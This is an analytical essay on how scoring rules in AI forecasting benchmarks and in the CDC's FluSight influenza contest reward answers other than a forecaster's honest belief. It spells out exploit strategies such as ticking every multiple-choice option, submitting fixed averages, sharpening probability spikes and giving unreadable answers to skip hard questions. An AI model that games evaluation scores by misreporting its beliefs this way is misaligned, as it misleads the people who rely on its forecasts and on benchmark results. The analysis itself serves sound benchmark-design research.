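The expected points for 1–1 and 1–0 are close, so small changes in the belief can reverse their order. Under the stricter treatment of draws, moving 1.3 percentage points of probability from 1–0 and 0–1 to 1–1 would put 1–1 ahead again. Under the generous treatment, making one side a slight favourite is enough to put 1–0 ahead. With averages of 1.4 and 1.2 goals, for example, 1–0 to the stronger side has an expected 0.95 points and 1–1 has 0.90, although 1–1 is still the more likely scoreline, by 12.5% to 10.4%.

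The instruction in LLM-SoccerArena's prompts is to give "the single most likely" score after 90 minutes, but the points are not consistent with that instruction. A forecaster with the belief in the last example should answer 1–1, but would expect more points for 1–0 whichever way the code treats draws. AI World Cup 2026 is harder to fault for this, since Shianifar and Faiud's description of their prompt lists a score for every match but does not define it as the most likely one.

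### Scorelines that disagree with the probabilities

LLM-SoccerArena also collects probabilities for the three outcomes, so its organisers could check whether a model's scoreline matched the outcome to which the model gave the highest probability. Without web search, the two matched in 69.0% of forecasts when the model had to give the scoreline first, and in 62.4% when it had to give the probabilities first. With search, the figures were 83.8% and 79.7%. Asking for probabilities first also raised the share of 1–1 forecasts by about 4 percentage points, while the average probability of a draw fell slightly.

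An honest forecaster would often produce a disagreement of this kind, though it can look like hedging. A Poisson variable with an average between 1 and 2 is most likely to equal 1. When both sides' average goals are in that range, the most likely scoreline is therefore 1–1, even if one side is the clear favourite to win. The paper makes the same point in general terms and doesn't treat disagreement as an error.

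Clustering on one scoreline is therefore weak evidence of misreporting. A forecaster who obeys LLM-SoccerArena's instruction will cluster its answers on 1–1, and one who maximises its points under AI World Cup 2026 will cluster them on one-goal wins. Neither needs to know much about the match. Glenister's contest included a lookup table that answered 1–1 for teams within ten places of each other in the world rankings and otherwise 2–1 to the higher-ranked team. Under a rule of 3 points for an exact score and 1 for a correct result, it earned 59 points, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 52 and behind the winning model with 67.

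In LLM-SoccerArena, different models also led on points and on probability scores. In the main comparison, which used forecasts made 24 hours before kickoff with the probabilities requested first, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier score, at 0.506, and averaged 1.36 points a match. GPT-5.5 had a Brier score of 0.517 and averaged 1.39 points. Neither difference is large enough to establish which model is better. The seven models' averages ranged from 1.17 to 1.39 points, and the uncertainty interval around each was wider than that range.

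### How prediction games deal with this

People who run prediction games know that players can exploit the scoring. In *Frauen tippen im Schnitt leicht besser als Männer* (Jung, 2024), Kicktipp's founder, Janning Vygen, says that 2–1 is often the best tip. Forecasts of 1–0 and 2–1 have the same winner and margin, so under Kicktipp's standard rule they differ only in their chance of being exact. Under the Poisson model, the chance of 2–1 divided by the chance of 1–0 is half the product of the two sides' average goals. So 2–1 is a better tip than 1–0 when that product is above 2, as it is when the sides average 2.0 and 1.1 goals.

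Kicktipp warns organisers of league contests about a cruder strategy, which is to forecast a home win almost always. Home teams win about half of league matches, and away wins and draws make up about a quarter each, so a player who does this is hard to beat in a small group. One suggested remedy raises the points for draws to 4 and 6 and for away wins to 4, 5 and 6, but leaves home wins at 2, 3 and 4.

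If the home side averages 1.6 goals and the away side 1.1, the chances are 49% for a home win, 25% for a draw and 26% for an away win, which is close to Kicktipp's proportions. Under the standard rule, predicting a 1–0 home win earns an expected 1.32 points, compared with 0.73 for 1–1 and 0.76 for a 1–0 away win. Under the modified rule, the figures are 1.32, 1.23 and 1.28, so the easy strategy of predicting a home win loses nearly all its advantage.

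The remedy works for the typical match but gives players a new incentive to back the away side in every even match. If both sides average 1.3 goals, the modified rule gives an expected 1.77 points for predicting the away win, 1.31 for 1–1 and 1.04 for the home win.

Kicktipp also offers organisers what it calls strategy bans. Kicktipp's *ESIK Tippspiel Game Rules*, which govern one group on the site, apply one such ban when a matchday has nine or more games. A player may use the same scoreline in no more than two-thirds of their forecasts, and 2–1 counts as the same scoreline as 1–2. A second ban sets the same limit for outcomes. These bans restrict clustering directly, but they can also penalise an honest player who thinks 1–1 is the most likely scoreline in most of the matches.

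### Knockout points decided the AI World Cup 2026 ranking

The choice of scoreline had little influence on which assistant won AI World Cup 2026, because the benchmark's other forecasts were worth far more points. Each assistant also predicted the group tables and the whole knockout bracket before the tournament began. An assistant that correctly placed a team in the final could earn 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12 points for that team's successive rounds, plus 20 for naming the champion.

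| Entry | Group matches | Group tables | Knockout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 254 | 248 | 242 | 744 |
| GPT-5.5 | 261 | 264 | 192 | 717 |
| Gemini | 259 | 248 | 192 | 699 |
| Qwen 3.7 | 270 | 221 | 196 | 687 |
| DeepSeek | 247 | 246 | 106 | 599 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 268 | 255 | 68 | 591 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 246 | 248 | 74 | 568 |
| Perplexity | 257 | 257 | 38 | 552 |
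| Perplexity Pro | 270 | 260 | 0 | 530 |
| Grok | 257 | 239 | 0 | 496 |

Across the ten entries, total points correlated strongly with knockout points (0.986) but barely with group-match points (0.055). The overall winner ranked eighth in the group matches, and Perplexity Pro tied for first in them but finished ninth overall. Shianifar and Faiud present the correlations as a description of these ten entries, not an estimate for AI models in general.

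Part of the spread may be unrelated to forecasting. Of the 48 teams, 32 reached the first knockout round, so any complete list of 32 teams must include at least 16 correct ones. The published rule gives 2 points for each, which guarantees at least 32 points. Poor football judgement alone therefore can't explain the zeros for Perplexity Pro and Grok. Either their brackets were incomplete or the scoring code differed from the published rule.

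Shianifar and Faiud recommend recalculating the leaderboard with other weights, which the table partly allows. Without the 20 points for correctly picking the champion, GPT-5.5 Thinking would still lead, by 724 to 717. But its lead depends on how much the organisers valued the knockout rounds relative to the group stage, because GPT-5.5 would overtake it if every knockout award were worth less than 46% of its published value.

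Using the group-match points column alone is risky, even though the ten entries are within 24 points of each other. In Glenister's list, replacing GPT-5.5's 21 predicted draws with wins for teams chosen by coin toss would have added an average of 29 points. Predicting winners instead of draws in the hardest matches could therefore move an entry from the bottom of the column to the top.

### Close misses in WorldCupArena (13 systems)

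Wang, Gui and colleagues report exact-score accuracy in one column and a measure called Scoreline in another. Scoreline is a form of proximity credit with a large award for the right result:

Scoreline = 45r + 25(1 − d/5) + 20(1 − t/6) + 10(1 − g/8).

Here r is 1 if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong, d is the error in the goal difference, t is the error in the total number of goals, and g is the sum of the errors in the two teams' goals. No term can fall below zero, and an exact forecast earns 100. A forecast of 2–1 for a match that ends 3–1 earns about 90. A forecast of 1–1 for a match that ends 1–0 is also off by one goal but earns only about 45 because it gets the result wrong.

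For the even match with averages of 1.3 goals, the expected Scoreline is 57.3 for 2–1, 55.7 for 1–0 and 54.4 for 1–1. Among these three forecasts, the expected Scoreline rises as the chance of being exactly right falls. The forecasts 2–1 and 1–0 have the same margin, but 2–1 scores higher because its total of three goals is closer to what the forecaster expects.

Readers can see the trade-off because the two measures are in separate columns, but both also count towards the benchmark's overall score. Within the group of measures for results and scores, exact accuracy has a weight of 20% and Scoreline 30%. In the even match, switching from 1–1 to 2–1 gains about 0.88 points through Scoreline and loses about the same through exact accuracy, so the effects nearly cancel out. They no longer cancel out when there is a clear favourite. For example, if the teams average 1.6 and 1.1 goals, the most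 likely scoreline is still 1–1, but its expected Scoreline is 53.1, compared with 63.8 for a 2–1 win by the favourite.

The headline comparison concerns Claude Opus 4.7 with thinking and search, which had the best accuracy on results and exact scores.

| Forecaster | Right result | Exact score | Scoreline as displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Thinking + Search) | 70.7% | 17.2% | 68.49 |
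| BetVictor, a bookmaker | 68.3% | 16.3% | 53.35 |
| Human fans | 69.7% | 15.6% | 53.40 |

Wang, Gui and colleagues conclude that the model was only slightly better than the bookmaker and the fans at predicting results and exact scores, and that its larger gain in Scoreline came from being closer to the actual score when it was wrong.

The displayed scores exaggerate the model's lead over the bookmaker. Before publication, the organisers pass each system's average Scoreline through an S-shaped curve that is steepest around 70, where most of the systems are. The curve keeps the systems in the same order but widens the gaps between them. Reversing it gives about 73.8 for the model and 70.6 for the bookmaker, so the displayed lead of 15 points is about 3 points on the original scale.

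A lead of that size could come from better knowledge of the matches or from a better choice of answer. The bookmaker's entry is the exact score its odds make most likely, and the fans' entry is the scoreline that most of them named. Neither was chosen to do well on Scoreline. In the even match, a forecaster with the bookmaker's beliefs would gain 2.9 points by answering 2–1 instead of 1–1. In the match with averages of 1.6 and 1.1, it would gain 10.7 points. Switching in fewer than a third of matches like the second would account for the whole lead.

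The answer format may have pushed the AI systems towards such answers. The benchmark's software checks that each system's scoreline agrees with its predicted result, so a system that expects the favourite to win has to give a winning scoreline, even if it thinks 1–1 is the most likely score. The description of the bookmaker's entry mentions no such check. The systems made many 2–1 forecasts. For example, 12 of the 13 gave that score for the Netherlands against Japan, which ended 2–2.

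LLM-SoccerArena offers some evidence against models having a large knowledge advantage over bookmakers. Its comparison with closing odds uses probabilities, so the choice of scoreline can't affect it. Two hours before kickoff and with web search, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a Brier score of 0.497, against 0.498 for the odds. Claude Opus 4.8, a later version of the model that led on Scoreline, had 0.517, slightly worse than the odds. The two benchmarks used different prompts and model versions, so Claude Opus 4.7 may still have known something the bookmaker did not. In WorldCupArena (13 systems), the model and the baselines also differed in when the forecasts were made and which matches they covered, so Wang, Gui and colleagues call the comparison descriptive.

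A fairer baseline would convert the bookmaker's odds into probabilities for every scoreline and submit the scoreline with the highest expected Scoreline. If the model still beat this baseline on the same matches, its closer misses would be much stronger evidence that it forecasts better.

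## What do numeric tolerances and multiple-choice credit reward?

FutureX and FutureWorld cover prices, elections, film charts and many other topics, so each needs several grading rules. *FutureX* (Zeng, Liu et al., 2025) sorts about 500 questions a week into four levels. Level 1 questions have a few options and one right answer. Level 2 questions have longer lists of options, and several may be right. Level 3 and 4 questions have rankings and numbers as answers, and the more volatile ones are in Level 4. Levels 1 to 4 count for 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the overall score. FutureWorld's daily benchmark has up to 50 questions of four types, and each type counts for a quarter of the score.

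The table gives the credit for one question, from 0 to 1. Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around their average.

| Question | FutureX | FutureWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one option | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 1 if right, 0 if wrong (questions with two options) |
| Choose any number of options | F1 | F1 |
| Rank k items | 1 if every item is in its place, otherwise 0.8 × the share of the k items that the answer names | No such questions |
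| Give a number | 1 − (miss / σ)², but never below 0, with σ taken over the past 7 days | 1 − (miss / 3σ)², but never below 0, with σ taken over the outcome and the seven values before it |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of ticked options that are correct, and recall, the share of correct options that the answer ticks. It equals twice the number of correct ticks, divided by the number of ticks plus the number of correct options. If a question has four correct options and an answer ticks three options, two of them correct, the answer earns 2 × 2 / (3 + 4) = 0.57.

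### A number between two possible values

Both benchmarks give numeric answers credit for being close to the correct value. The credit falls with the square of the error and reaches zero at a certain distance, which this section calls the tolerance.

Suppose a regulator will either keep a price at 100 or raise it to 110, and a forecaster gives these outcomes probabilities of 60% and 40%. With a fixed tolerance of 20, the forecaster maximizes its expected credit by reporting 104, the mean of its belief, even though it considers that price impossible. The expected squared miss is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 36 = 24, so the expected credit is 1 − 24/400 = 0.94. Reporting 100 gives an expected squared miss of 40 and an expected credit of 0.90.

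With a tolerance of 6, the best report is 100, which earns 0.60. Reporting 104 earns only 0.33, because it gets partial credit if the price stays at 100 and nothing if the price rises to 110.

The best report jumps from 100 to 104 when the tolerance passes about 7.7, rather than rising gradually. In general, if a forecaster gives probability p to the likelier of two values a distance d apart, the mean becomes the best report once the tolerance exceeds d√p.

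An evaluator can therefore change the best report by replacing the measure of volatility. *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) uses 1% of the true value in its tests on past FutureX questions, because the original standard deviations weren't available. For the regulated price, that makes the tolerance about 1, and the best report is 100 however much the price has moved in the past week.

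### A tolerance that depends on the outcome

FutureWorld's tolerance isn't known when the forecaster answers. According to *FutureWorld*, the tolerance depends on the standard deviation of eight consecutive values, the last of which is the outcome. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* describes the same calculation, with "the target-day value plus the seven most recent historical values". A surprising outcome raises the standard deviation, which widens the tolerance for forecasts that missed it.

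Suppose the regulated price has been 100 for seven days and then jumps by an amount J. The average of the eight values is 100 + J/8, and their squared distances from it add up to 7J²/8. Dividing this sum by 7 gives a sample variance of J²/8. The squared tolerance is nine times the variance, or 9J²/8. A forecaster who reported no change has a squared miss of J², and so loses 8/9 of the credit and keeps 1/9, whatever the size or direction of the jump.

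The opposite mistake, predicting any value other than 100 when the price stays at 100, scores about 0. All eight values are then equal, so their standard deviation is zero, and the formula divides only by the tiny constant it adds to avoid dividing by zero.

If a forecaster gives probability q to one particular jump and 1 − q to no change, its expected score is q for reporting the jump and (1 − q) + q/9 for reporting no change. Reporting the jump has the higher expected score only if q is above 9/17, or about 53%. Values in between do worse than the full jump because they also score 0 if nothing changes and score less if the jump happens.

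The incentive to report "no change" is stronger when the forecaster doesn't know the direction. If a rise and a fall of equal size are equally likely, reporting either one has a higher expected score than "no change" only when the total chance of a change exceeds 72%. A forecaster that is 70% sure of a change, with 35% on each direction, expects to score 0.38 by reporting "no change" and 0.35 by reporting a rise or a fall.

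The effect also appears when the price has been moving. Suppose the last seven values were 97, 103, 97, 100, 103, 97 and 103, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 3. The forecaster again thinks the price has a 60% chance of being 100 and a 40% chance of being 110.

| Rule | Tolerance if the outcome is 100 | Tolerance if it is 110 | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureX, one standard deviation of the past seven values | 3 | 3 | 100 |
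| Three standard deviations of the past seven values | 9 | 9 | 104 |
| FutureWorld, three standard deviations including the outcome | 8.3 | 13.5 | 102 |

Under FutureWorld's rule, a forecast of 102 has an expected credit of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for 100 or 104, even though 102 is neither the mode nor the mean of the forecaster's belief. The forecaster loses less credit for a miss after a jump than after a quiet day, so shifting the forecast towards the quiet-day value raises expected credit.

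An organiser could remove this effect by calculating the standard deviation from the seven past values alone. If those values were identical, the tolerance would be zero, so the rule would also need a minimum tolerance, which FutureX's formula lacks.

Including the outcome when setting the tolerance also guarantees some credit to a forecaster that reports the average of the past seven values. A large miss widens the tolerance, so this forecaster earns at least 1/9 whatever the history, and would usually earn much more. If the daily values were independent draws from one normal distribution, its average credit would be 0.87.

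### Ticking more options than can be right

FutureWorld's example of a simple multiple-choice question is a Japanese football match with three options: a win for Shimizu S-Pulse, a draw, or a win for V-Varen Nagasaki. Exactly one will be correct. An answer that ticks k options, including the correct one, has F1 of 2/(k + 1). If the forecaster ranks the options by probability as p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, its expected credit is

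- p₁ for ticking one option,
- (2/3)(p₁ + p₂) for ticking two,
- (1/2)(p₁ + p₂ + p₃) for ticking three.

Ticking the next most likely option raises the expected credit if its probability is more than half the expected credit from the options already ticked. The second option is therefore worth adding if p₂ is more than half of p₁, and the third if p₃ is more than a third of p₁ + p₂. Once an option fails this test, all the less likely ones fail it too.

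In the even match from the football section, each side has a 36.8% chance of winning and a draw has 26.4%. Ticking one win earns an expected 0.37 and ticking both wins earns 0.49. Ticking all three options earns 0.50 with certainty, so the best answer contains no forecast. The incentive to tick extra options remains even when there is a clear favourite. With probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%, ticking only the favourite earns an expected 0.60, while ticking the first two options earns 0.63.

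The prompt templates in the appendix of *FutureWorld* don't prevent an agent from ticking every option when a question has three or more. For both simple questions, which have three or four options, and difficult ones, which have five to 26, the prompt tells the agent to list "all the correct option(s)", says there may be one or several, and sets no limit on the number of ticks. An agent that ticks win, draw and loss breaks the instruction, since it can't believe that all three are correct, but its answer is in a valid format. The prompt for two-option questions does forbid the tactic by asking for a single option, and the grader gives 0 to any answer that ticks both.

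Without that safeguard, ticking both options would guarantee a score of 0.67. Zeng and colleagues require an exact match for FutureX's Level 1 questions, but *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* describes F1 as the metric for both Level 1 and Level 2. Under F1, a forecaster less than two-thirds sure of a yes-or-no answer would do better by ticking both options, unless the answer format prevents it.

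### Fixed answers against frontier agents

*FutureWorld* includes a four-day test of six agents with web search. The last row of the table below shows the lowest score that a fixed answer would have received, where the fixed answer is to tick every option on choice questions and give the seven-day average on numeric ones. All scores are out of 100.

| Agent | Simple choice | Difficult choice | Numbers | Overall |
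|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max Thinking | 47.38 | 15.73 | 11.70 | 39.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.77 | 7.95 | 18.84 | 37.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.14 | 20.28 | 16.84 | 37.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.31 | 20.78 | 5.17 | 36.88 |
| GLM-5.1 | 45.71 | 2.79 | 15.24 | 33.75 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.70 | 6.33 | 15.24 | 32.07 |
| Fixed answer, guaranteed minimum | 40 to 50 | 7 to 33 | 11 | – |

On simple questions with one correct option, ticking every option guarantees 50 points when there are three options and 40 when there are four. None of the six agents reached 50. If at least three-quarters of the simple questions had three options, ticking every option would have beaten all six. Any questions with several correct options would raise its score further. The sample is small because the benchmark has at most ten simple questions a day.

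The range for difficult questions runs from 26 options to five, again with one correct. Grok 4.20 and GLM-5.1 scored lower than the fixed answer would have even if every question had 26 options. Some of their zeros may have come from formatting, because the grader marks an answer wrong if it includes an option's text as well as its letter.

On numeric questions, GPT-5.4 averaged less than half the guaranteed minimum score. Submitting the seven-day average every time would have raised its overall score to at least 38.4 and moved it from fourth place to second.

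These scores are evidence against the agents having exploited the rules. An agent that ticked every option whenever it was unsure should not score below the guaranteed minimum. The low numeric scores probably come from reading the wrong data. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* gives an example from FutureWorld about migration into the Chinese province of Hebei. The right answer was 4.48, but two versions of an agent answered about 27 the day before the outcome because they had found a different statistic.

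Later systems did better in the same paper's test on questions from 2 to 6 May 2026, where all 11 scored at least 52 on simple choice, 40 on difficult choice and 45 on numbers. Ticking every option on every simple question would probably no longer win, but ticking extra options on the uncertain ones would still help. A forecaster who gives three options probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% raises their expected score on that question by ten points by ticking the first two instead of only the first.

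Systems still do badly on some days. In *FutureWorld*'s separate comparison of agent frameworks, the five systems tested on 5 May scored between 0 and 21 on simple-choice questions, where selecting every option would have earned at least 40.

### When several options can be right

F1 was designed for questions with several correct options, but it can reward ticking extra options there too. FutureWorld's example of a difficult question lists 22 words and names that Google might mention on its next earnings call. Suppose a shorter version lists four words, and the forecaster gives each a 40% chance of being mentioned, independently of the others. The forecaster's expected F1 is 0.27 for ticking one word, 0.40 for two, 0.47 for three and 0.53 for all four, so it maximizes its expected score by ticking every word, even though it thinks each one will probably not be mentioned.

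Zeng and colleagues describe FutureX's Level 2 rule in two incompatible ways. Their formula is F1, but an earlier passage describes a harsher rule, under which leaving out a correct option halves the score and ticking a wrong one reduces it to zero. The two rules encourage opposite mistakes. Suppose a forecaster gives option A a 90% chance of being correct and option B a 60% chance, independently:

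| Answer | Expected credit under F1 | Expected credit under the harsher rule |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.72 | **0.63** |
| A and B | **0.82** | 0.54 |

Under the harsher rule, the forecaster should leave out an option it thinks is probably correct. *Diverse by Reasoning* (Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used FutureX's scoring function without changes on 100 past questions and describes the Level 2 score as F1.

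Level 2 also includes questions that can have only one right answer. For example, Zeng and colleagues ask who will win the polka-dot jersey, the prize for the best climber, at the 2025 Tour de France. The calculation for football matches applies directly to this question.

Level 2 credit can decide a place on the leaderboard. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* reproduces the official FutureX results for the third week of March 2026, in which the paper's own agent, Milkyway, scored 60.85 overall and another agent, MiroFlow, scored 57.55. On Level 2, Milkyway scored 82.26 and MiroFlow 72.82, a gap that after weighting accounts for 1.9 of the 3.3 points between them. Milkyway may have identified the right options more precisely or selected more options, and the published averages don't show which.

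### Rankings and missing answers

FutureX's ranking rule gives credit for order only if the whole list is correct. A forecaster that names the right ten films for a box-office chart but lists them in reverse order scores 0.80. One that puts nine films in the right places and gets the tenth wrong scores 0.72.

A forecaster may therefore expect a higher score from reporting a ranking other than the most likely one. Suppose a forecaster predicting the top two films gives 40% to A then B, 30% to C then D, and 30% to C then E. Reporting A then B earns an expected 0.40. Reporting C then D earns an expected 0.42, made up of 0.30 from the chance that the whole list is right and 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.12 from the partial credit for naming C when E comes second.

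The formula also assumes the answer contains exactly k items. A grader that counted the overlap without checking the length would give 0.80 to a forecaster that named every film in cinemas.

Chetlapalli and colleagues built a grading rule into a forecasting method that collects answers from up to 25 models. For Level 2 questions and rankings, the method submits the answer that would earn the most credit, on average, when graded against each of the other models' answers. It treats the collected answers as a belief and selects the best report among them, much like the method of Tomov and colleagues. On the 100 past questions, combining all 25 models this way scored 0.296, against 0.265 for the single model with the best record on other questions. This comparison can't separate the effect of pooling the models' knowledge from the effect of fitting the answer to the rule.

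A forecaster could also raise its average by giving unreadable answers to the questions it finds hardest, because the protocol for past FutureX questions in their paper leaves out any question for which the grader can't interpret the model's answer. Chetlapalli and colleagues prevent this for their combined forecasts by counting a tied vote as a miss. Only 40 of the 2,500 individual answers were unusable, so the exclusions hardly affected their results.

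### Separate columns for exact answers and extra ticks

*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter version of these rules to 300 past FutureX questions. Refusals and unreadable answers score zero. On the 263 questions with a single answer, ticking an extra option also reduces the score to zero, so ticking every option earns nothing. F1 applies only to the 37 questions that can have several correct options, which carry extra weight but make up only 21% of the total score.

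For these 37 questions, Ma and colleagues report how often the whole answer was right alongside the F1 credit. They also report the omission rate, which is the share of correct options that a model missed, and the false-selection rate, which is the share of wrong options that it ticked. These are five of the 27 configurations they tested:

| Model and reasoning setting | Exactly right | F1 credit | Omissions | False selections |
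|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, default | 43.2% | 78.3% | 18.1% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 41.4% | 69.1% | 31.4% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 36.9% | 74.3% | 23.8% | 20.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, default | 35.1% | 73.3% | 28.0% | 11.8% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite, default | 30.6% | 70.9% | 24.4% | 21.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest share of exactly right answers but only the twelfth-highest F1 credit. Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite was exactly right much less often but earned slightly more credit. It selected more of the correct options and also more of the wrong ones. With only 37 questions, small differences in credit mean little, but the columns show that the two models earned similar credit in different ways.

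They would also expose an agent that ticked everything, because it would have no omissions but a false-selection rate of 100%. Milder hedging is harder to spot. One question was which book series would be finalists for the 2026 Hugo Award, and four of the options were correct. In one attempt, GPT-OSS 120B ticked a single correct option and earned 0.40. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ticked three correct and three wrong options and earned 0.60. The prompt's instructions were to give the complete correct set, with no mention of partial credit, so all six may have been Claude's sincere predictions. But a forecaster that assigned some of them low probabilities could have submitted the same six letters to gain expected credit.

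## What did near-miss credit do to influenza and rainfall forecasts?

Contests that collect probabilities can also give credit for near misses. The best-documented example is FluSight, an influenza forecasting contest that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched in the winter of 2013/14. Every week of the flu season, teams from universities, companies and government laboratories forecast seven quantities: the week the season starts, the week it peaks, the height of the peak, and the level of illness one, two, three and four weeks ahead. The level of illness is the percentage of patients at a network of clinics who have flu-like symptoms. For each quantity, a team divides its probability among the possible weeks or narrow ranges of the illness level, called bins.

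### Why the CDC counted the neighbours

The CDC began grading with the logarithmic score in 2014/15, according to *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*. This strictly proper score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a team gave to the actual outcome, so a probability of 100% scores 0 and a probability of 30% scores −1.20.

A year later the organisers switched to the multibin logarithmic score, which adds up the probabilities of the outcome and its nearest neighbours before taking the logarithm. If the season peaked in week 10, a team got full credit for any probability it had placed on weeks 9, 10 and 11. For levels of illness, the organisers at first counted one bin of half a percentage point on either side. From 2016/17 they used bins a tenth of a point wide and counted five on either side.

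Clinics report late, so the CDC keeps revising its influenza figures, and a forecast can miss the final figure because of a revision. McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues (2019) explain in *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* that the organisers credited near misses to reduce the effect of these revisions on the scores. According to Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2018), in *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*, the organisers consulted the participants and chose a margin too small to have much effect on policymakers' decisions.

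The new score was also easy to explain. The CDC averaged each team's scores and undid the logarithm to get a "skill" between 0 and 1. Under the multibin score, skill is roughly the probability that a team typically placed within the margin around the true value. In 2015/16, the median team had a skill of 0.66 for the national level of illness one week ahead.

### Why a sharper forecast scores better

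Bracher (2021), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, shows what this change did to the incentives. Suppose a team gives outcome y the probability p(y), and the rule counts d neighbours on either side. The multibin score is

M(y) = ln[p(y − d) + … + p(y + d)].

The bracket contains 2d + 1 probabilities. Dividing their sum by 2d + 1 gives their average, which can be written b(y), so

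M(y) = ln b(y) + ln(2d + 1).

The averages b(y) form a blurred copy of the forecast, in which each outcome's probability is spread equally over that outcome and its neighbours. (The identity needs d empty categories at each end of the scale, so that blurring doesn't move any probability off the scale.) The last term is the same for every forecast, so the CDC was applying the ordinary logarithmic score to a blurred copy of each team's forecast.

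The ordinary score is strictly proper, so a team gets its best expected score when the blurred copy of its forecast matches its belief. It therefore has to submit a forecast sharper than its belief, which the blurring then spreads out. The table shows three of Bracher's examples for the peak week, where one week on either side also counts.

| Forecast | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 | Expected score |
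|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief A | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | −0.270 |
| Best report for A | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Belief B | 16.7% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% | −0.637 |
| Best report for B | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 | −0.462 |
| Belief C | 60% | 20% | 12.5% | 5% | 2.5% | −0.417 |
| Best report for C | 0 | 91% | 0 | 9% | 0 | −0.256 |

With belief A, an honest team gets the maximum score of 0 only if the peak comes in week 4. If it comes in week 3 or week 5, one of the team's three weeks is outside the window, so the score is ln(2/3), or −0.405. The team's expected score is two-thirds of that, or −0.270. A team that claims to be certain of week 4 scores 0 in all three cases.

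A team with belief B reports 50% for week 3, 50% for week 5 and nothing for week 4. Blurring gives a third of each 50% to the week itself and a third to each neighbour. Weeks 2, 3, 5 and 6 then have 16.7% each, and week 4, which receives a share from both sides, has 33.3%. These blurred probabilities match the team's belief. But a hospital manager who read the submitted forecast would conclude that the season couldn't peak in week 4, the week the team considers most likely.

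No report matches belief C exactly after blurring, so Bracher found the best report numerically. It assigns 91% to week 3, which the team thinks has a 20% chance, and 0% to week 2, which the team thinks has a 60% chance.

Unlike the probability-weighted credits in the central-bank example, the multibin score doesn't reward a team with a wide belief for putting 100% on one answer. If a team with belief B put everything on week 4, its forecast would have no probability within one week of a peak in week 2 or week 6. The CDC replaced any score below −10 with −10, so the team's expected score would be a third of −10, or −3.33. The best report therefore clusters probability on fewer values, while keeping some close enough to every outcome the team thinks possible to earn credit.

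How much a team can gain by misreporting depends on the width of its belief. Suppose it thinks the peak is equally likely to come in any of nine consecutive weeks. If it reports that belief honestly, its expected score is −1.189. If it instead puts a third of its probability on each of the second, fifth and eighth weeks, it scores ln(1/3), or −1.099, whichever of the nine weeks the peak comes in. The gain is 0.09, compared with 0.27 for the belief spread over three weeks. Blurring hardly changes a forecast that is already wide and smooth, so the team has less to correct by misreporting.

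### The test on the Los Alamos forecasts

Bracher then tried the strategy on real national forecasts that Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the strongest teams, had submitted throughout the 2016/17 season. He treated each forecast as the team's belief, computed the report with the highest expected multibin score, and graded both versions against what happened. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

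| Forecast quantity | As submitted | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Illness one week ahead | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| Two weeks ahead | −0.81 | −0.75 |
| Three weeks ahead | −0.85 | −0.78 |
| Four weeks ahead | −0.89 | −0.84 |
| Week the season starts | −0.39 | −0.33 |
| Peak week | −0.48 | −0.43 |
| Height of the peak | −0.62 | −0.59 |

The altered forecasts scored better on all seven quantities, although the alteration used only the submitted probabilities and the scoring formula, and no other information about influenza. Scores improved most for forecasts of the level of illness one week ahead. After alteration, those forecasts consist of spikes with empty gaps between them, and Bracher doubts that public health experts could use them.

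A gain of this size could have affected the ranking. Averaged over the seven quantities, the altered forecasts scored 0.061 higher, which means that the originals had about 6% less skill. Osthus (2022), in *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*, calculates that a 6% loss of skill would have lowered a model by just over one place on average in the national and regional contests from 2016/17 to 2018/19, and by almost three places if the model was in the top ten. The comparison is rough, since Bracher's test covers one team's national forecasts in one season, but it suggests that a leading team could have moved up the ranking by altering its forecasts, without predicting flu any better.

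### Did any team do it?

Bracher strongly doubts that any team set out to game the score, but thinks teams could have done so unknowingly by using the contest's score to tune their models on past seasons.

The most successful team, Brooks and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, avoided this problem in at least one important step. They combined several forecasting methods into one and chose the weight of each using the ordinary logarithmic score, partly because it is proper, even though the CDC was ranking teams by the multibin score. The CDC still ranked their system first of 14 in 2015/16. *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* reports that the same team came first in every season from 2014/15 to 2017/18. A team could evidently win FluSight without tuning these weights to its scoring rule. Other teams may still have hedged unintentionally, and nobody appears to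 have compared the teams' submissions with what they believed.

### The reply and the change of rule

Bracher first made the argument in a short journal letter in 2019. Reich, Osthus of Los Alamos, Matthew Biggerstaff of the CDC and others answered it the same year in *Reply to Bracher*, whose subtitle gives their aim as "to maximize public health interpretability". Bracher describes the reply as discussing how useful different scoring rules are in public health. An earlier paper by Reich and others had defended the multibin score as a measure of "accuracy of practical significance" while acknowledging that it was improper.

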